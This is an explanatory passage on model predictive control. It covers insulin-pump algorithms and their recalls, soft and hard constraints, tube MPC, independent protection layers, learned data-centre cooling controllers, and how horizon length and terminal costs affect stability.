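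The controller sets only the rate of insulin delivery, which can't go below zero. It can't remove insulin from the body, so its only response to an overdose is to stop delivery and wait, though the wearer can eat sugar. The algorithm adjusts basal insulin, the steady background supply. The wearer normally tells the system about meals and requests a larger dose, called a bolus, to cover them.

CamAPS FX is a phone app developed from work at the University of Cambridge. The user enters their body weight and total daily insulin dose, and the algorithm estimates how strongly they respond to insulin and how long each dose stays active, according to *Safety of options to "Boost" (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and "Ease-off"*. *Real-World Evidence Analysis of a Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that the app recalculates the insulin delivery rate every 8 to 12 minutes and that its default target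 is 5.8 millimoles of glucose per litre of blood (mmol/L). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the app in May 2024.

Insulet's Omnipod 5 runs its algorithm inside a disposable pump, or pod, that sticks to the skin for up to three days. Every five minutes it forecasts glucose for the next 60 minutes and gives a tiny dose of insulin if needed. The glucose target can be anywhere from 6.1 to 8.3 mmol/L. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the system can deliver at most four times the wearer's adaptive basal rate, which it recalculates from recent insulin use at each pod change.

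Doses that are each within the cap can still add up to too much insulin. Suppose the adaptive basal rate is 1 unit an hour, so the cap is 4 units an hour, or a third of a unit every five minutes. Three hours at the cap would deliver 12 units instead of 3. If a unit lowers the person's glucose by 2 mmol/L, the extra 9 units would eventually lower it by 18 mmol/L, while the recommended range is only 3.9 to 10 mmol/L.

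So the system has to track the insulin that is still working, known as insulin on board. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* explains that Omnipod 5 adds the insulin its algorithm delivered automatically to what remains of earlier correction and meal doses. A setting between 2 and 6 hours determines how long a dose counts. If glucose is below target when the user asks for a bolus, the calculator subtracts the insulin on board from the suggested dose. The insulin on board figure is a simple forecast, and an incorrect duration setting would make it wrong.

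Omnipod 5 can go into a limited mode after more than 20 minutes without sensor readings. In this mode, according to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*, it gives the lower of the adaptive basal rate and the rate programmed into the pump. CamAPS FX has a similar fallback. Australia's medical-device regulator, the TGA, says the app reverts to the pump's preset basal rate if it stops working on an incompatible phone.

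### What the trials found

*Parents' views about healthcare professionals having real-time remote access* describes the design of KidsAP02, a trial of CamAPS FX that enrolled 74 children aged 1 to 7 at seven centres in Austria, Germany, Luxembourg and the UK. Each child spent 16 weeks on automated delivery and 16 weeks on an ordinary pump with a sensor, in random order, with a break between the two periods. The children used the same pump, sensor and phone in both periods, so the comparison isolates the algorithm.

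With the algorithm running, the children spent 8.7 percentage points more of their time in the target range, or about two extra hours a day. Time below the range hardly changed. There was one severe low-glucose event with automated delivery and none without. These results come from *Closed-loop systems*, a review that also covers three other randomized trials of the Cambridge algorithm. The last two columns of the table give the number of events with automated delivery, then the number without.

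| Participants | Design | Change in time in range | Severe lows | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 children aged 1–7 | Crossover, 16 weeks each way | +8.7 points | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 133 aged 6–18 | Two groups, 6 months | +6.7 points | 4, 3 | 2, 0 |
| 86 aged 6 and over | Two groups, 12 weeks | +10.8 points | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 37 aged 60 and over | Crossover, 16 weeks each way | +8.6 points | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

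Some of the 133 children and teenagers used a different configuration of devices, called FlorenceM. Across the four trials, there were five severe lows with automated delivery and five without it. There were also three cases of ketoacidosis, all with automated delivery. The improvement in time in range is consistent, but the trials had 330 participants in total, and emergencies were too rare to show whether automation makes them more or less common.

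*Closed-loop therapy* reports a randomized trial of Omnipod 5 in adults. Users of the system spent 61% of their time in range, compared with 44% for the control group. In a 12-month analysis of about 70,000 ordinary users, also reported there, the median time in range was 61% for those aged 2 to 17 and 66% for adults, with about 1% of the time below range in both age groups. That analysis had no control group, but it suggests that the system keeps lows uncommon outside a clinic's supervision.

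### What went wrong in use

CamAPS FX uses the total daily dose in its calculations, and a user in Germany entered a figure that was far too high. *Field Safety Notice* (2023), from the app's manufacturer, CamDiab, explains that the algorithm would correct such an error by itself within three to four days but could deliver too much insulin until then, with the greatest risk on the first day. The app already asked users to confirm the figure, and CamDiab added a cap on what they could enter.

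Later that year, a quirk of the phone's operating system restarted a countdown, which could make the app repeat a bolus that the user had requested once. CamDiab had received one report of this. The software already had a check against repeated countdowns, but the check had a one-second gap that missed this case. CamDiab closed the gap and also barred any bolus within a minute of the previous one (CamDiab, *Urgent Field Safety Notice*, 2023). In both cases, the manufacturer responded to the failure of a more complicated mechanism by adding a simple limit that needs no forecast.

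False sensor readings are harder to handle than missing ones. In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of certain FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors that could read too high. The American College of Physicians (2024) reported two injuries and a risk of severe low glucose. Given such readings, a controller would deliver more insulin, possibly without exceeding its dose limit. Other sensors of the same family read too low. Their maker, Abbott, had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by early 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues most serious recall for certain glucose monitor sensors* (2026). These figures are for the sensors, which many people use without an automated pump.

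The largest recent recall of Omnipod 5 involved the pump itself. In March 2026, Insulet began recalling about 1.24 million pods from 49 production lots because some had a torn internal tube that let insulin leak inside the pod. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) lists 476 serious injuries and no deaths as of April 17. A separate FDA recall notice covers pods with a tear just above the skin and lists 24 serious injuries as of May 20.

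The algorithm could command reasonable doses of insulin that leaked before reaching the wearer. The system presumably still counted the leaked insulin as insulin on board, which would have made it less likely to deliver more. The dose limit was useful in one way. When glucose stays high despite repeated doses, the system may reach its maximum automated delivery and alert the user, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 ACE Pump* (2026). The alert indicates only that the doses aren't having the expected effect, not that insulin is leaking, and some leaks produced no alert.

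Most of the injuries in these pump recalls came from too little insulin, which a limit on the maximum dose cannot prevent. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps, a different product, because false blockage alarms made them suspend delivery until the user responded. Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Switching off the tank's heater is usually safe, but an insulin pump that stops for too long can put its wearer in hospital, so Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX both fall back to a background dose instead of stopping delivery.

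## Limits on what may happen to the plant

Caps on insulin doses and heater power matter because of their effects on the patient's glucose and the tank's temperature. MPC lets engineers limit these outputs directly. For the tank, the limit is $y_j \le 40$ at every step $j$ up to the horizon.

A limit on the tank's temperature, unlike a limit on the heater's power, is checked only against the forecast, so a bad plan can pass if the model is wrong. Suppose the tank is at 30 degrees and the heater is three times as strong as the model assumes. The model forecasts 32 degrees after one step at full power, so the plan passes, but the tank reaches 42.

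*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for two cooling plants run by neural networks. The software was guaranteed never to recommend a forbidden setting, but it could keep temperatures and flows within limits only if its prediction model was correct.

### A limit that no action can meet

Now suppose the model is perfect, the tank is at 38 degrees, and a hot feed is about to add 6 degrees. With the heater off, the next temperature is $0.9 \times 38 + 6 = 40.2$. The heater can't go below zero, so no permitted action keeps the temperature within the limit of 40. Control engineers call such a problem infeasible.

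The overshoot is minor. If only one batch of feed is hot, leaving the heater off brings the tank down to 36.2 a step later. Turning the heater off is the best move, but an optimizer with an absolute limit of 40 rejects it because the tank still exceeds the limit. The optimizer finds no acceptable plan, so it returns no heater setting when the plant needs one.

Qin and Badgwell explain that output limits can leave the optimization with no solution, because a disturbance may be larger than the available inputs can cancel. Sensible input limits don't cause this problem. Shell's 1983 method put both kinds of limit into the optimization and had no clear way to recover when there was no solution.

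### Slack, and what it costs

The usual remedy is to turn the hard constraint into a soft one. Engineers add a slack variable $\epsilon_j$, the number of degrees by which the plan may exceed the limit at step $j$, and add a penalty on it to the objective:

$$y_j \le 40 + \epsilon_j, \qquad \epsilon_j \ge 0, \qquad \text{penalty} = \rho\,\epsilon_j^2$$

With the hot feed on its way, the problem now has a solution, with the heater off and a slack of 0.2.

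The optimizer may also violate a soft limit that it could have met. Suppose someone sets a target of 42 degrees and leaves the limit at 40. The optimizer then minimizes $(y-42)^2 + \rho(y-40)^2$. With $\rho = 1$ the tank settles at about 41 degrees, with $\rho = 9$ at 40.2, and with $\rho = 99$ at 40.02. Because a squared penalty is tiny for tiny violations, the optimizer always accepts a small violation if it brings the output closer to its target.

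A penalty proportional to the violation, $\rho\,\epsilon_j$, avoids this. In the example, with any $\rho$ above 4, the controller holds the tank at exactly 40 whenever the heater can. But this threshold depends on the rest of the objective, and would be 20 if the target were 50. Someone has to choose $\rho$, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get usable penalty values for their cooling plants.

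Nearly all the commercial products in Qin and Badgwell's survey enforced soft output limits when calculating control moves. The exception, DMC-plus, achieved a similar effect by treating the limit as a target whose weight rose as the output approached it. Only three products offered optional hard output limits, and Qin and Badgwell warn engineers to use them with care. Recent designs still combine hard and soft limits. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a simulator for scheduling work across data centres, includes an MPC controller with hard limits on temperature and capacity and slack on other constraints.

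### How a hard limit can destabilize a plant

The other reason for the caution, besides infeasibility, is that some outputs first move in the wrong direction. For example, when a boiler takes in more cold water, the water level may drop before it rises, because the cold water collapses steam bubbles.

Suppose that raising an input by one unit lowers the output by 1 at the next step, then leaves it 1 higher than it was originally from the step after that. If a disturbance has pushed the output 1 above its limit, the right correction is to cut the input by one unit. The output rises to 2 above the limit for one step, then returns to the limit and stays there.

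A hard limit rules that out, because it forbids the temporary rise. To meet the limit at the next step, the controller has to raise the input by one unit. The output would then be 2 above the limit at the following step, so the controller has to raise the input by two units, then four, then eight. The output stays within its limit at every step, but the input keeps growing in the wrong direction until it reaches its own maximum and the problem becomes infeasible. A soft limit with a long enough horizon avoids this by allowing the output to exceed the limit briefly.

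### Dropping limits in order, and switching off

Penalties tend to spread a violation over all the limits, even though some limits matter much more than others. In the late 1980s, vendors began to rank the limits. Adersa's HIECON and PFC let engineers rank hard output limits by priority, and dropped the least important when the problem became infeasible.

Suppose the tank's limit of 40 degrees protects the product's quality and a second limit, of 45, protects the tank's lining. When the hot feed arrives, a controller that ranks its limits drops the limit of 40 and plans within the limit of 45. Whatever its weights, it can't then plan to exceed the lining's limit to improve the product. But ranking only determines which limit the controller drops first, and a feed that added 12 degrees would take the tank to at least 46.2, past both limits.

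Some controllers switch themselves off. DMC-plus did so, with a warning, if it found no way to stop an output such as a tank's level from steadily rising or falling. It also switched off if its plan ended too far from the intended resting point. Engineers could mark an instrument as critical, and both DMC-plus and Honeywell's RMPCT switched off at once if that instrument failed. If a less important instrument failed, they kept running for a while, using the model's forecast in place of the missing reading.

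Switching off the controller leaves the plant to the operators and the simple PID loops, which is safe only if they can control it. If the tank's controller shuts down and leaves the heater at its last setting of 7.6 kW, the hot feed raises the tank's temperature to 44 degrees, compared with 40.2 if the controller stays on and turns the heater off.

### Plans that leave room for another plan

The hot feed came from outside, but a controller can also make its own problem infeasible. For example, a car might be 21 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second. The brakes can slow it by at most 2 metres per second each second. The controller plans three seconds ahead, and its objective rewards speed.

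One plan is to drive at 9, 7 and then 5 metres per second. The car then covers exactly 21 metres and reaches the wall without passing it, so the plan breaks no limit within the horizon. A second later, the car is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 9 metres per second. Even under full braking it will cover $7 + 5 + 3 = 15$ metres in the next three seconds, so no permitted plan is left. Full braking from the start would have stopped it in 20 metres.

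A controller has recursive feasibility if every solvable problem leads, after the first action, to another solvable problem. The standard way to get this is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, which is a set of states from which a simple known rule keeps the plant within its limits forever. Plans that end outside the set are forbidden, whereas a terminal cost only adds to a plan's score. For the car, the set contains every combination of distance and speed from which full braking stops it short of the wall. The plan 9, 7, 5 ends outside this set, while the plan 8, 6, 4 ends inside it, with the car 3 metres from the wall and needing 2 metres to stop.

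After the car carries out the first second of its plan, the controller has at least one legal plan for the next calculation, which is the rest of the old plan followed by one more second of full braking. That plan also ends in the terminal set, so the same proof applies at every later step.

According to Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers*, the first rigorous stability proof for MPC with limits came almost two decades after the first successful applications. The proof about the car has a large gap, because it assumes that the car moves exactly as forecast. On a wet road, the car may end the first second closer to the wall than planned, and the rest of the plan may no longer work.

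### Tube MPC

David Mayne, María Seron and Saša Raković closed that gap for linear models in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (2005). Their method, tube MPC, keeps the real plant within a fixed distance of the plan and keeps the plan at least that far inside the limits.

Suppose disturbances can heat or cool the tank by at most 1 degree per step. The controller plans for an imaginary tank that has no disturbances, with temperature $z$ and heater power $v$. The real heater gets the planned power plus a correction, which removes 0.8 kW for every degree by which the real temperature $x$ exceeds the planned one and adds 0.8 kW for every degree by which it falls short:

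$$u = v - 0.8\,(x - z)$$

Subtracting the imaginary tank's equation from the real one gives the gap between them, $e = x - z$:

$$e_{\text{next}} = 0.9e - 0.4e + w = 0.5e + w, \qquad |w| \le 1$$

Each step halves the old gap and adds at most 1 degree. If every disturbance is as bad as possible, the gap grows from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2 without passing it. The real temperature therefore stays in a band, the tube, that extends 2 degrees either side of the plan. To keep the real tank at or below 40, the optimizer applies a tightened limit to the imaginary one:

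$$z_j \;\le\; 40 - \frac{w_{\max}}{1 - 0.5} \;=\; 40 - 2 \;=\; 38$$

The correction can use up to 1.6 kW in either direction, so the planned power has to stay between 1.6 and 8.4 kW. The usual target of 38 degrees and the 7.6 kW needed to hold it just fit within the plan's limits. The imaginary tank moves exactly as forecast, so once it has a terminal set, the argument about the car's leftover plan applies to it too, and the real tank never passes 40 degrees.

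The guarantee costs money because it requires the kind of margin that companies bought MPC to reduce. If disturbances could reach 1.5 degrees, the tightened limit would be 37 and the operators would have to lower their target.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem applies only to disturbances of at most 1 degree. If the hot feed arrives unannounced with the tank at 38 degrees and the heater at 7.6 kW, the tank reaches 44 degrees. This disturbance is 6 degrees, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

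Widening the bound to 6 doesn't help. The tube would then extend 12 degrees either side of the plan, and the correction would need 9.6 kW in either direction, which a heater with a range of 0 to 10 kW can't supply. At 40 degrees with the heater off, the tank loses 4 degrees per step, so no controller can guarantee that the tank stays within the limit if every feed might add more than 4 degrees.

The bound must also cover errors in the model. If the real heater is 10% stronger than modelled, at 7.6 kW it adds an unplanned 0.38 degrees per step, over a third of the allowance. If it is three times as strong, the error is 7.6 degrees per step. The method as described also needs an accurate temperature reading. A thermometer that reads 3 degrees low would move the tank's real temperature out of the tube, and the data would not show it.

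Engineers estimate the bound from plant tests and past records, which can only show the largest disturbance so far. Of the products in the 1999 survey, only RMPCT automatically tuned itself for the worst case within the user's estimate of the model's error. Engineers checked the others by changing the model in simulation and seeing whether the controller still worked.

Forecasting stops being worthwhile when the model is poor enough. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2014 study of buildings in which simple rules outperformed MPC once the model's uncertainty exceeded about 67%.

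### Protection layers

Process plants rely on separate protection layers, not MPC, to prevent accidents, whether or not a theorem applies to the controller. These layers are equipment or logic that acts if the plant reaches a dangerous state, whatever the controller is doing.

One such layer on the tank could be a high-temperature trip set at 45 degrees. It has its own thermometer, logic unit and switch in the heater's power supply. If the reading reaches 45, the switch opens and stays open until a person resets it. The trip makes one comparison and forecasts nothing, so an error in the prediction model can't affect it.

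A sealed tank would also have a relief valve. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure inside is high enough to push it open, and the contents then escape to a place the designers chose. The valve needs no electricity or software. Engineers size it for the worst credible case, such as a heater stuck at full power.

The international standard IEC 61511 covers the electronic part of this protection in the process industries, called the safety instrumented system. This is a set of sensors, logic and shut-off devices that brings a plant to a safe state. Engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how often it would happen and how bad it would be, and work out how reliable each trip has to be. The standard grades this reliability by safety integrity level. A level 1 trip fails between one in 10 and one in 100 times when the plant needs it. The range is one in 100 to one in 1,000 at level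 2, and one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 at level 3.

The standard lets engineers credit ordinary control systems, including MPC, with only a little risk reduction. Unless a company builds its control system to the same standard as the trips, engineers may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from a protective function that runs on it. They also may not assume that the control system has dangerous failures less often than about once every 11 years.

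The layers have to be separate because a fault in a part they share can defeat both. Suppose the tank's controller fails dangerously once in 10 years and the trip fails one time in 100 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, the tank overheats about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the two share a thermometer, and falsely low readings from it cause a tenth of the controller's failures. In those cases the trip does nothing, because it uses the same false reading. The tank then overheats once in 100 years from this cause alone, however reliable the rest of the trip is.

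Separation also means that engineers can retune the controller, replace its model or give it a more ambitious target without touching the trip.

Separate equipment can still fail. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a petrol tank. The independent high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it was not working. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people.

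Trips are also useful only if someone has identified the dangerous state in advance, a simple instrument can detect it, and the plant can reach a safe state in time. The tank meets all three conditions. An insulin pump meets fewer, because it cannot remove insulin already in the body.

### Learned predictors in Google's data centres

To improve data centre cooling, Google used neural networks in 2016 to forecast a site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total energy use to the energy its computers use. The system recommended settings that were forecast to improve PUE, and people applied them. According to Google (2016), two more groups of networks forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would stay within operating limits. The limits on outcomes therefore depended on forecasts, as they do in MPC.

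The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and Google moved to direct control, which Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, and neural networks forecast how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. An optimizer picked the combination that had the lowest forecast energy use while satisfying the safety constraints.

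Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. One estimated how uncertain the predictor was about each action and discarded actions with low confidence. Most of the others would have worked even if the forecasts were worthless. The system checked each action against the operators' list of constraints, and the data centre's local control system checked it again against its own list. Monitoring software checked for violations and responded to them by moving the plant to a neutral state, with a handover designed to avoid sudden changes. The older rules remained as a backup, and operators could take over at any time. Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some of the savings.

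#### MPC on the server floor

A separate Google project used MPC in the strict sense. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) controlled the fans and water valves of several dozen air-handling units on one large server floor. Their model was linear, and the controller solved the whole problem again every 30 seconds.

The constraints applied only to the inputs. Each fan and valve had a range and a maximum change per step. Temperature and air pressure appeared only in the objective, as squared distances from their targets. The controller therefore had no output limits that could make the problem infeasible, and no rule against plans with a high forecast temperature.

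Lazic and colleagues trained the model on three hours of random movements of the fans and valves within a safe range. They compared it with a model trained on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data. Under comparable conditions, the controller that used the second model cost 7% more to run and kept temperature and pressure less close to their targets. The ordinary records suffered from the closed-loop problem, since the existing controllers had hardly varied the plant's operation.

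#### Two buildings with BCOOLER

Luo and colleagues worked with the building-controls company Trane on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, their system, BCOOLER, generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that all met 59 limits on actions. Ten neural networks then forecast each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, as well as 24 readings that had their own limits.

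BCOOLER discarded a combination if the average forecast $\mu$ of any such reading, plus a margin $\sigma$ for the disagreement among the ten networks, passed its limit:

$$\mu + \sigma \le \text{limit}$$

For a minimum, the margin works in the other direction. The system usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest forecast energy use, again allowing for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to collect data.

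The margin $\sigma$ resembles the tightened limit in tube MPC, but it measures how much the forecasts of ten networks differ, whereas the tube's 2 degrees follow from a bound on every possible disturbance. Networks trained on the same records can give similar forecasts that are all wrong, and early versions did. The old rule-based controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the networks learned to forecast from the sensor readings and ignored the settings. Their average error was low, but they gave every candidate the same forecast, so the forecasts couldn't distinguish a safe candidate from a dangerous one. The engineers caught this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the forecast with what cooling experts expected.

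Infeasibility was a problem here too. The building managers had never had to write their limits down in this form, and some of the limits conflicted, so at times no combination met them all. Control then went back to the old rules, as it also did if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance. Staff at either company could disconnect BCOOLER, but only a person at Trane could switch it on again. Over the trial, BCOOLER met the limits on outcomes most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some of the limits were so tight that neither controller could meet them.

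BCOOLER also worked around a faulty sensor. The water supply had a limit of 45°F, and the sensors in the chillers read 2 degrees higher than the one on the supply pipe. BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the supply sensor was right. If that sensor was reading low, the water was actually at 47°F. An output limit applies to a measurement, so when an optimizer keeps the reading close to the limit, an error in the instrument can put the true value past it.

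Other work on learned cooling also supports checking a controller's actions. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected. It broke temperature limits far less often than controllers trained with penalties for breaking them, and still saved substantial power.

#### Savings and present status

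| Source | Plant | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A live data centre, 2016 | 40% of cooling energy |
| Gamble and Gao | Several Google data centres, 2018 | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling |
| Lazic and colleagues | One server floor | About 9% of the floor's cooling cost |
| Luo and colleagues | University chiller plant | 9% of energy |
| Luo and colleagues | Mixed-use building | 13% of energy |

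Luo and colleagues have the most trustworthy figures, because they alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules for three months and compared hours with similar weather and demand. They had also tuned the old rules beforehand, which made the rules harder to beat. Gamble and Gao compared their system with past performance, and its advantage grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Lazic and colleagues compared single days of MPC with a week of the old controllers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* credits them with a 17.9% cost reduction, but that figure matches the drop in their controller's objective, and Lazic and colleagues' estimate of the saving in money was about half as large.

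Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) reports that the 40% figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, though it has been criticized for lacking peer review. The report warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

It is unclear whether Google still runs the 2018 system. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, but presents the 2016 test result as if it applied to all of Google's data centres. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but doesn't mention AI control of cooling. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper that promotes other environmental uses of AI at length, doesn't mention it in its passages on data-centre efficiency either. Luo and colleagues' evidence comes from two trials, which *A Survey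 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes from a broad, lasting rollout.

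## How far ahead the controller looks

Events beyond the prediction horizon don't affect a controller's choice unless an engineer adds a term to represent them. The car that reached the wall had a three-second plan that broke no limits, because the trouble began in the fourth second. A short horizon is a drawback in a refinery but could be useful in an AI system, since a system that scores only the next hour has no obvious reason to prepare for next year.

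### Long enough for the plant

The horizon depends on how quickly the controlled system responds. A walking robot or a self-driving car typically plans from one to several seconds ahead. A refinery controller usually looks ahead tens of minutes to several hours, and a building controller that stores heat overnight may need a full day. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers generally make the horizon long enough to capture the steady-state effect of every planned move, which is the effect that remains once the outputs have settled.

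The tank settles slowly. An extra kilowatt eventually raises its temperature by 5 degrees, but only 27% of that rise appears within three steps. Reaching 90% takes 22 steps, and reaching 99% takes 44. By the industrial rule, a controller that plans three moves would need a horizon of about 46 steps, because the third move comes two steps after the first and its effect takes another 44 to settle. The three-step horizon still works because the tank starts to warm as soon as the heater's power increases.

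A short horizon does more harm in the earlier example of an input whose one-unit rise lowers the output by 1 at first, then leaves it 1 higher. Suppose the operators want the output to rise by 1, and the controller's model is perfect. With a one-step horizon, the controller forecasts only the initial drop, so it cuts the input by one unit. The output reaches the target at the next step, but holding it there requires cutting the input by two more units, then four. With a two-step horizon and a single planned move, the drop and the rise cancel out in the score, and the controller does nothing. With a ten-step horizon, it raises the input by 0.8, and later calculations close the rest of the gap.

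An industrial controller's horizon is short compared with human affairs, but not compared with the plant's dynamics. Two hours may cover nearly all the effects of a valve movement on a distillation column. An AI system that signs contracts or publishes software might need a horizon of years to cover as much of the effects of its actions.

### Selling too early

Suppose a battery holds 10 units of energy and can sell them all within an hour. The price is 5 per unit for three hours and 20 in the fourth. A controller with a three-hour horizon can plan to earn at most 50, and its objective gives it no reason to wait. If it sells in the first hour, its next calculation includes the price of 20, but the battery is already empty. A controller with a four-hour horizon waits and earns 200.

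Engineers can get the same result with the three-hour horizon by adding a terminal value (a terminal cost with the sign reversed), which credits the plan for each unit left at the end of the horizon. With a credit of 20 per unit, a plan that sells nothing scores 200 and a plan that sells everything scores 50, so the controller waits. The credit has to be roughly right. At 4 per unit the controller would sell for 5, and at 25 it would keep the energy even when the price reached 20.

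Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *How long is long enough?*, using four simulated storage systems and Danish electricity prices from late 2024. Each schedule committed the store to one day of trading, and a common choice is to plan 48 hours ahead. To test whether a horizon is long enough, they make two plans, one that has to leave the store as empty as possible at the end of the horizon and one that has to leave it as full as possible. If both plans can leave the same amount in the store after the first day, no later price can change what the store should do today. The four-hour horizon in the example passes this test, because the best plan sells nothing in the first hour whether the store has to end up empty or full.

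For a store that could fill in 12 hours, the shortest sufficient horizon was often above 48 hours. For stores that needed 56 hours to fill, it was always well above 48 hours, and the longest was 410 hours, or 17 days. The shortest sufficient horizon also varied a lot over time, which is an argument against a fixed horizon.

Sometimes no finite horizon is long enough to determine the best decision today. Prat and colleagues give an energy storage example in which every later price is slightly below today's. Waiting will not bring a better price, but selling now and buying back later would lose money because charging and discharging waste energy. Whether to sell today therefore depends on whether the store must end up empty or full, however distant the end is.

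Hydropower operators have the same difficulty. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) models two linked reservoirs that take 156 and 283 hours to empty. It values the water left at the end of the planning horizon by multiplying the energy that water could generate by the average price. Water in the upper reservoir is valued more highly because it can generate power there and again at the lower one.

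*DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes two ways to pass a longer-term plan down to a daily schedule. Planners can require a certain storage level at the end of the day or put a value on each unit of water left. Similarly, in a refinery's control stack, a slower level sends the MPC controller a target. In both cases, a system with a short horizon carries out a plan made with a much longer horizon.

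Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning* that too high a water value leaves reservoirs too full to absorb a large inflow, while too low a value leads to shortages. They cite Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona, where operators in the early 1980s kept too much water and then had to release so much that it severely eroded the spillways.

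### A terminal cost for the tank

Control theorists use the same device to prove that an MPC controller is stable, meaning that the plant converges to its target and, if it starts near the target, stays near it. According to Grüne's *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (2013), the first systematic account of the conditions for this proof was probably a 2000 survey by David Mayne, James Rawlings and colleagues.

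For the tank, the cost of a step is the squared distance from 38 degrees, $\ell(x) = (x-38)^2$. Suppose that after the horizon the heater simply stays at 7.6 kW, the power that holds 38 degrees. The distance from the target then shrinks by a tenth at every step, so each squared distance is 0.81 times the one before. The total cost of the infinite future is

$$F(x) = (x-38)^2\,(1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots) = \frac{(x-38)^2}{0.19}$$

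The controller uses $F$ as its terminal cost and minimizes

$$V(x_0) = \min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_j) + F(x_N)$$

The terminal set is every temperature up to 40 degrees, because a tank that starts in that range never exceeds its limit while the heater is held at 7.6 kW.

With the tank at 20 degrees and $N = 3$, the best plan is full power throughout, which takes the temperature to 23, 25.7 and 28.13. Its score is $324 + 225 + 151 + 513$, or 1,213.

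The controller carries out the first step, and the tank reaches 23 degrees. It could now follow the rest of the old plan and then run one step at 7.6 kW. This plan scores 889, which is the old score of 1,213 minus the 324 for the step just taken. The extra step adds nothing because $F$ already included its cost. The optimizer can always choose this plan, so the new optimal score is at most 889. It finds a better plan, full power again, which scores 784.

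The general proof takes the same steps. It requires that from every state in the terminal set, some permitted action keeps the plant in the set and lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that step:

$$F(x_{\text{next}}) \le F(x) - \ell(x)$$

The leftover plan then always gives

$$V(x_1) \le V(x_0) - \ell(x_0)$$

So the optimal score falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. Because the score can't go below zero, the costs of the steps must shrink towards zero, so the temperature converges to 38. Adding up the inequalities also shows that the tank's total cost is at most 1,213, however long it runs. As with recursive feasibility, the terminal set ensures that the leftover plan is permitted. Like the proof about the car, this one assumes that the plant moves exactly as forecast.

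The tank's terminal cost took one line of algebra to derive. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) write in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* that such terms are often hard to design, and that simplifying assumptions can make the controller overly conservative. A terminal set also rules out some starting states, because the plant must be able to reach the set within the horizon (*Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, 2026).

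The industrial controller DMC-plus penalizes any difference between the last planned input and its steady-state target. Qin and Badgwell explain that, if the penalty is large enough and the plant is stable, this is roughly equivalent to constraining the final state.

### Stability from a longer horizon

A long enough horizon can make the controller stable without any terminal terms. The optimal score may then fall by less than the full cost of each step, but Grüne shows that it still falls by at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of that cost:

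$$V_N(x_1) \le V_N(x_0) - \alpha\,\ell(x_0)$$

Here $V_N$ is the optimal score over $N$ steps with no terminal cost. Any $\alpha$ above zero is enough for stability. To calculate it, engineers need numbers $\gamma_K$ such that the best $K$-step score is never more than $\gamma_K$ times the cost of the present step. Grüne's formula is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(\gamma_N - 1)\prod_{i=2}^{N}(\gamma_i - 1)}{\prod_{i=2}^{N}\gamma_i - \prod_{i=2}^{N}(\gamma_i - 1)}$$

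For the tank, holding the heater at 7.6 kW gives $\gamma_K = 1 + 0.81 + \dots + 0.81^{K-1}$. The formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.47 for $N = 3$ and 0.88 for $N = 10$. The controller's total cost is at most $1/\alpha$ times the lowest possible, so this bound falls from about 2.1 to 1.14 times the optimum. As the horizon grows, $\alpha$ approaches 1.

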